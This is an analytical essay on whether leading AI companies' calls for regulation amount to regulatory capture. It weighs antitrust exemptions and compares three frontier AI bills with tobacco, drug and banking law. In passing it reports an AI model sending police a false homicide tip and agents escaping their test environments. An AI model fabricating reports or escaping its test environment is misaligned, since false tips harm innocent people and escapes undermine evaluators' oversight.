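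The companies got a voluntary arrangement, an accord signed at the White House on September 29 in which they promised to police themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Trump had no interest in new regulation. But in October, after one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the administration told AI companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional".

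The companies renewed their requests on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government might gain the power to block training as well as releases. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Fifteen months earlier, Brockman had helped launch the fund that targeted Bores.

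Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described these statements as begging and noted that Congress had still passed no new law.

These rules would affect competition differently. The richest companies can most easily afford a fixed testing cost. A cap on capability would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited at the limit. A compulsory wait between models would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies if it applied to everyone, much as limits on cigarette advertising made it harder for challengers to overtake Marlboro. If it applied only to the most advanced models, it would give followers time to close the gap.

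### The request for an antitrust exemption

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four consumers had quoted both remarks in a lawsuit by September 20. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, and praising a competitor's essay falls well short of signing a pact.

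A slowdown could be profitable even if it kept nobody out of the market. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $20 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If both wait a year, they keep their customers and put off $40 billion in spending, while the customers wait a year for a better product. If only one waits, it may lose its customers. A cartel would want an agreement to wait for the savings, but a company that sincerely feared its next model would want one too, because slowing down alone would be so expensive.

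AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

The request drew opposition from the left as well as the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Erickson's column, which The Patriot Post also ran, told the companies to stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection at all, or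 whether existing law could distinguish it from collusion.

Of the companies' requests, the exemption should raise the most concern about capture. A broad exemption could let companies settle the pace among themselves, whereas under a license they have to influence the public agency that decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A narrow exemption covering only agreements a regulator had approved would carry much less of this risk.

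### The case against the companies

David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In August 2026 he called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing while China, which would not adopt the same rules, moved ahead. In November he said that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

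In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller made a similar case on behalf of ten-person start-ups. He compared the proposal to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. He also argued that restrictions on open-weight models would push businesses into renting access from companies such as Anthropic.

A ten-person start-up is unlikely to train a frontier model, though. If a training run costs $500 million and the tests cost $10 million, testing adds 2% to the cost, and a company that can pay for the training can probably pay for the tests. Testing costs are a bigger obstacle for a start-up that adapts somebody else's open-weight model. It might spend only $200,000 on the adaptation, and a $10 million test would end the project. The effect on start-ups therefore depends largely on whether an adapted model counts as a new one.

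Investors have warned of an oligopoly since 2023. In June of that year Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to describe the campaign for AI regulation. The Baptists, he argued, were the sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers were the executives who wanted a government-approved cartel. In August 2026 another investor, Gavin Baker, criticized what he saw as Anthropic's vision of a future in which only the company and the government decide who may use the most powerful AI. Baker also said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, which Anthropic denied.

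In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects to the word "capture", arguing that big business has no need to capture these regulations because it created them. The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* attributes a similar view to Adam Thierer of R Street, who thinks established AI companies often write the rules themselves.

Carney is right that "capture" suggests a regulator that started out independent, and no federal AI regulator with this kind of power exists. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal. Writing the first draft is an advantage, but legislators can still change the bill or let it fail, as they did with the tobacco bills that Philip Morris helped write.

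Dave Karpf's criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition to regulation, because he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the company that is winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, decide how fast every company should develop AI. His objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

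Critics sometimes disagree about what would prove their case. Erickson found it suspicious that Amodei left product liability out of his requests to Congress. Another writer in the Washington Examiner accused Anthropic of pulling up the ladder by supporting laws that add new liability costs. If a company looks guilty whether it supports liability or leaves it out, its position on liability is weak evidence of its motives.

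### The companies' defenders

Amodei answered Sacks and Baker on X in August 2026. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people outside that bubble see it as a limit on corporate power. He considered both views too simple. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also favored leaving room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

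Exempting small developers is a good answer to the complaint about ten-person start-ups. In the simple model of a $5 million rule, a large company loses money if its small competitors are exempt and stay in business. The answer is weaker for a company just big enough to be covered, which would face the same tests as Anthropic with far less revenue.

Exempting small developers also carries a safety risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. The more small developers a law exempts, the more of these models it leaves unregulated. A company that supported a wide exemption would look less self-interested, but it might be supporting a worse safety law.

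Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepts that large firms usually find rules easier to follow, but does not see this as a strong argument against regulation. Restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules better than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. This comparison favours his argument, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It is fairly concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason. The same could be true of AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps most companies out.

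In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would prove they were only after regulatory capture. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. These steps disadvantage Anthropic without burdening its rivals, but they are small compared with the slowdown Amodei wants, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

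Some defenders of regulation argue that the charge of capture serves companies that want no rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how a swift campaign to portray AI regulation as needless bureaucracy helped reverse federal policy and made European governments more hesitant. The institute is critical of the large AI companies, so it has no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. Many of the loudest critics of regulatory capture also have money at stake. Sacks, Baker and Andreessen all invest in technology companies, and Andreessen's firm was paying for a campaign against state AI laws.

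That doesn't make them wrong about fixed costs, any more than Anthropic's interests make Amodei wrong about the danger. But the charge of capture can become impossible to answer. When large companies oppose a safety bill, their lobbying may kill it, as happened with SB 1047. If their support also counts against a bill, no safety rule that affects them can be acceptable.

### Studies of industry influence

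Most of this argument rests on essays, posts and newspaper columns. Wei and colleagues were more systematic: they asked each of 17 experts how industry influences AI policy and counted the answers. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to), 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. Seven described officials deferring to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

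These figures measure what well-informed outsiders believed in early 2024, not how often each method worked. The experts' emphasis on agenda-setting looks perceptive after September 2026, when an essay by the head of one company changed the subject of debate in Washington within a day, an effect that no lobbying disclosure would have recorded. Agenda-setting is also the hardest form of influence to condemn, because people would expect a company that had found a real danger to raise the alarm.

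Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, map how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments are complicit in it. They start from the view that the industry has gained unprecedented economic, political and social power over the past decade. Their attention to complicity is useful because capture is usually described as companies outwitting a well-meaning regulator, which they did not have to do when Trump approved a voluntary system in place of new laws. But tracing who influenced a policy cannot establish what a company privately expected to gain from it.

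Thousands of internal memos help answer that question for Philip Morris. No comparable archive exists for any AI company. Freedom-of-information requests have produced some of what companies told governments, including OpenAI's arguments about European law, but companies word their letters to regulators carefully. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought some private emails into court, mostly about how the founders set up and controlled the company. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its executives have ever discussed what mandatory testing would do to their competitors.

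A lawsuit could change that, as lawsuits did for tobacco. If the consumers' antitrust case survives the companies' attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the slowdown, including any that mention market share.

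## Comparison of legal texts: which features carry over to frontier AI licensing

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, only one of which would create a full licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ a lot in when a company needs the government's agreement and who does the testing.

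Congress has not passed any of these bills. Any still pending when its current term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the details may well change.

### Three bills and an informal license

The licensing bill is the MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill relies on private "independent verification organizations" to check models and safety measures, rather than on direct government testing.

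The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

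The SAFE draft's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

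| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
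| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire an independent verifier for continuing assessment |

None of these developers would need permission to release a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

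The July version would also have displaced state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, so a developer may have to satisfy several governments at once. This matters for competition because each new set of rules adds fixed costs.

The government's informal licensing system of voluntary tests and export controls is still in place. The June 2026 order that set up the tests emphasizes cybersecurity and national security rather than broader safety, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the current approach. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

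The informal system changes the baseline for judging the bills. A licensing law would be a new barrier to entry in a free market, but it could help a challenger that already faces unwritten rules, because the challenger probably has fewer contacts in Washington than OpenAI or Anthropic and less idea of what officials expect.

The July FRONTIER Act would have narrowed the government's options by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A leading company could support the bill for that reason alone, whatever its effect on smaller competitors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's own leaked draft to be even weaker.

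### Feature by feature

| Feature | Main precedent | AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | New drugs and new tobacco products | Present in MONITOR; close to it in SAFE; absent from FRONTIER |
| Grandfathering | Cigarettes on sale in February 2007 | Mostly absent from FRONTIER; possible under an approval rule |
| Fixed cost | All three laws | Present in all three bills |
| Size thresholds | Dodd-Frank | Present in FRONTIER; the other bills also target only advanced models |
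| Government fees | Tobacco fees based on sales; drug review fees since 1992 | Absent from FRONTIER, but companies pay private auditors |
| Regulator familiar with large firms | Drug approval | Likely under MONITOR and SAFE; less important under FRONTIER |
| Rivals beyond reach | Unauthorized e-cigarettes | Present, because of foreign open-weight models |

The MONITOR Act is closest to drug regulation and the FRONTIER Act to Dodd-Frank. Neither has much in common with the parts of the tobacco law that protected Marlboro, the exemption for old brands and the limits on advertising. That weakens the tobacco comparison, even though tobacco provides the best evidence of a market leader wanting regulation.

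The 1962 drug amendments were expensive largely because companies had to prove that their drugs worked. The AI bills are more like the 1938 law because they focus on safety, and developers would not have to prove that a chatbot gives good advice. Testing for safety alone might therefore be much cheaper. But it might also be hard to finish, because evaluators can always think of another way a model might cause harm, whereas a drug trial has a planned end.

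Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The test resembles the FDA's public health standard for new tobacco products, but a developer could release a model without passing it. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then decide whether to act.

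#### Older models

Grandfathering was valuable to Philip Morris because people smoke the same brand for decades. AI customers switch to better models within months, so an exemption for models already on sale would soon be worth very little. The July FRONTIER text gives old models only a small advantage, because a large developer's safety plan must cover all of its frontier models and only the public reports are limited to new or substantially modified ones.

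Deciding when a changed model counts as a new one is harder. Under the July text, a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, makes it a new model if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The detailed criteria are undecided, and the regulator would have 180 days to write them. Strict criteria could produce the same kind of disputes as in tobacco.

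The bill is also unclear about start-ups that adapt somebody else's open-weight model. The 10²⁶ operations include the original training run as well as later changes, so a start-up that added only a little training might arguably have made a frontier model. It would still owe only the lowest-tier reports unless it met the revenue and spending tests. Those reports would be a much smaller burden than the $10 million in testing costs that critics of Anthropic's proposals might fear for such a company.

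The SAFE draft's 18-month delay could help incumbents more than grandfathering would. Today's leaders could release several generations of models before the tests began, while a challenger that entered after the delay would have to pass them with its first model. The leaders' next models would have to pass the same tests, though, so the leaders would keep only the customers and experience they had gained during the delay.

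#### Private verifiers and a small regulator

Tobacco companies pay the FDA in proportion to their sales, which puts the largest share on Philip Morris. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no equivalent fee. AI companies would instead hire private auditors, whose prices probably depend more on the work involved than on the client's sales.

To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Its independence would still be fragile, because the top tier contains only about five companies. A verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by giving one a bad report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that,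 with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised a different objection to a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It warned in the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. This could matter to a challenger whose main asset is a clever training method. But the audits in the July text apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, and the leading companies have the most secrets to lose.

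The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill sets up its regulator in one line of the definitions, then gives it a long list of rules to write. The bill provides no money for the office.

The workload need not be large. If five companies each submitted six models a year, and ten evaluators spent two months on each model, the agency would need about 50 evaluators. If the law also covered 1,000 adapted models a year, the agency would need more than 1,700 evaluators to give every model the same attention. The definition of a new model could therefore determine whether a queue forms, and the agency's familiarity with large companies would begin to matter if one did.

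Carpenter's model of drug approval can be used to estimate how much a company's familiarity to the regulator might matter. In the earlier example, the drug and its maker were equally uncertain, and a familiar company had a six-month head start. AI models may be more unpredictable than their makers, which would shorten that head start. If the uncertainty is 4 for the model and 1 for the maker, an unknown company starts with a total of 5 and a familiar one with 4, so their starting precisions (the inverse of uncertainty) are 0.20 and 0.25. At the same rate of learning as in the earlier example, the unknown company needs about 18 days to catch up.

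This makes AI look less vulnerable than drugs to favoritism through familiarity, if models really are the larger unknown. But the SAFE draft's evaluators would work inside the companies and could learn a great deal about each one's habits. Familiarity can also hurt a company, since an evaluator who has watched its agents escape their test environments may want more time with its next model.

### What the tiers could cost

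Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say its thresholds protect small companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one supporter said that tying coverage to AI spending spares "smaller innovators" from "unnecessary federal red tape".

To show who might carry the heaviest burden, the table assumes that compliance costs every large or very large developer $20 million a year, that the reports in the lowest tier alone cost $1 million, and that each company also meets the revenue test for its tier. It adds up costs over three years because the July thresholds count spending over that period.

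| Developer | AI spending over three years | Compliance cost over three years | Share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold | $100 million | None | 0% |
| Frontier developer | $500 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Large | $1 billion | $60 million | 6% |
| Very large | $10 billion | $60 million | 0.6% |

A company that has only just become large is worst off. It loses 6% of its AI budget, or about three weeks of spending every year, while the largest companies lose about two days of spending. That is a real handicap, but probably not enough on its own to make a serious challenger give up. If the challenger stays in the market, the leader has paid $60 million and gained very little.

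The tenfold gap between large and very large developers is also probably exaggerated. Very large developers would have to pay a verifier as well as an auditor, and they tend to have more models to examine. Banks with 33 times the expenses had compliance costs about 11 times as high. If AI costs followed the same pattern, a developer with ten times the spending would pay nearly five times as much to comply, or about 2.9% of its spending. The newly large company's share would be roughly twice that, rather than ten times.

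The revenue test favors well-funded newcomers over established companies, contrary to what critics of AI regulation usually predict. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had raised over $3 billion and could train a frontier model without telling anyone. The July text closes part of this gap by requiring the basic reports from anyone above the computing threshold. But a company without revenue still avoids the yearly audit, however much it spends, and so receives less outside scrutiny.

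The penalties, by contrast, are a heavier burden on smaller companies. Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, regardless of the company's size. A full year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, or 1.2% of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion. A company that had barely passed the $50 million revenue test might bring in $17 million a year, and the maximum fine for a single day would be 6% of that. Regulators could set smaller fines for smaller companies, but the largest companies might treat even the maximum as an ordinary business expense.

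### Entry is already expensive

A newcomer to frontier AI needs a huge amount of computing power, researchers who know how to use it, and investors willing to wait for their money. Each member of the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion in three years. When competing takes that much money, it is hard to blame an annual audit for the shortage of competitors. Small cigarette makers and community banks needed far less money to operate, so the same compliance cost could affect their survival much more.

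The high cost of entry also supports the opposite conclusion, because with so few companies able to compete, losing even one would matter. In the textbook model of n identical companies that each choose how much to produce, the gap between price and cost is proportional to 1 ÷ (n + 1). Going from six companies to five widens the gap by about 17%, while going from 6,500 to 6,499 makes no noticeable difference. A rule that rarely drives anyone out could still harm customers a good deal if it stopped the one challenger that was about to succeed.

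AI start-ups also lack the long patent protection that helps drug start-ups survive. An AI developer that proves its model safe gains some credibility, as a drug company does from a convincing trial, but competitors may overtake the model before the developer benefits much. The survival of drug start-ups is therefore an imperfect reason for optimism about small AI companies under a licensing law.

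Thresholds only partly address this problem. A small developer can grow for years without paying anything for compliance, which gives it an advantage over the leaders. But it takes on these duties just as it becomes a serious competitor. Under the July text, it would have to publish its safety plan and hire an auditor within 90 days of crossing the $1 billion threshold or within a year of the law passing, whichever was later.

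Some banks responded to Dodd-Frank by staying just below $10 billion in assets. AI companies have less reason to do this, because a developer that stopped spending at $990 million would fall behind companies that kept going, while a bank can be comfortably profitable at $9.9 billion. The threshold would more likely cost a challenger money than stop its growth, though a company that specialized in cheap models might still decide not to compete at the frontier. A challenger could also sell itself to a much larger company, as small drug companies often do, but the tiers count the revenue and spending of affiliates, so the sale would bring heavier duties.

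The July text lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising the spending threshold as AI becomes more expensive would protect challengers. The computing threshold, however, would need to fall over time, because better methods let companies train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028 and would no longer be subject to the frontier duties.

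Efficient developers, who may well be the incumbents, would benefit first. A leader with better methods could build a strong new model below the computing threshold, while a less efficient challenger would have to exceed the threshold to match it. But published methods spread quickly and could help challengers build such models below the threshold too. Either way, a fixed threshold would become a poorer guide to which models are dangerous.

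### Delay in a market that moves every few months

Delay would probably matter more than audit fees under an approval system. If a new model earns most of its money in its first six months, a 60-day review would take up a third of that time. A review lasting 507 days, the FDA's recent average for tobacco products, would be almost three times as long as the whole six months. A drug with ten years of patent protection left would lose less than 2% of that time to a 60-day review.

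At first sight, a leading AI company that asks for approval rules puts itself at a disadvantage. The most advanced model is the most likely to raise new safety questions, and followers can catch up while the leader waits for approval. Philip Morris was in the opposite position, since its market-leading product needed no approval and its challengers' new products did.

But, as with drugs, a market leader with older products to sell can survive the wait for approval more easily than a start-up. A small difference in review times also matters more when products have short lives. The 18-day advantage for familiar companies in the Carpenter example would equal a tenth of a six-month sales period.

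The effect depends heavily on whether the rule covers internal use. If a company needs permission only to release a model, it can use the model to write code and design the next one while it waits. A leader with a strong model would lose sales but could still extend its technical lead. The SAFE draft prevents this by also requiring tests before internal deployment. Its possible limits on the rate of improvement would affect competition much as Amodei's proposed speed limits would.

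### Open-weight models from abroad

Foreign open-weight models are the AI equivalent of the unauthorized vapes that undercut Altria's licensed products. Under the theory of raising rivals' costs, these models could keep prices so low that the leading companies would lose money from a licensing law.

This holds only where the models are close substitutes. A business that summarizes invoices may be happy with a free model that is a few months behind. A company searching for flaws in its own software before attackers find them may need the best model, and would pay more for it. A licensing law could therefore leave competition strong in ordinary uses but weaken it at the frontier, where the leading companies argue for regulation.

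The law might also apply to the foreign models. The July FRONTIER text covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which, as written, includes a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. The government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the government could put pressure on American cloud companies that host foreign models, and most businesses would rather change models than risk breaking the law.

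Restricting open-weight models would help incumbents more than any audit requirement, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. It could also be justified if a model with removable safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon. The critics have a stronger case here than on compliance costs, but a licensing law need not include such a restriction. If the government licensed American developers and left foreign models alone, the leading companies would have more reason to oppose the law than to support it.

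### Harm to people who are not customers

Cigarettes and bad drugs mostly harm the people who use them. The AI bills mainly address harm to people who may never have used the product. For example, an attack by someone else's AI agent could disable a hospital's computers. Banking is the better comparison here, since a large bank's failure can put people out of work even if they never had an account there.

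This strengthens the argument for regulation, and it gives a careful company an honest reason to want it. Someone who buys an AI model to write software gains little from paying extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger commit a crime. A developer that spends more on preventing such crimes may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. The more careful developer would have good reason to support a rule that made all developers spend the money, even if the rule didn't drive out any competitors.

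The liability provision in the SAFE draft would also make companies consider these victims. Its effect on competition would depend partly on whether a developer could pay damages. A giant company could lose billions of dollars in court, but a start-up with few assets would go bankrupt long before it had covered the damage from a disaster. The start-up therefore has less to fear from a very large claim. Insurance requirements could change that, but liability alone does not obviously favor incumbents.

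Yet third-party harm also makes capture harder to notice. Patients with a serious illness know they are waiting for a drug, and smokers can find out what is in a cigarette. The future victims of an AI accident don't know who they are, so they cannot organize to demand a stricter test. Meanwhile, the companies being tested will be in contact with the regulator every week, and their customers will want the next model quickly. Over time, that pressure seems more likely to make the tests too easy than too hard, which would help a challenger about as much as the leading company.
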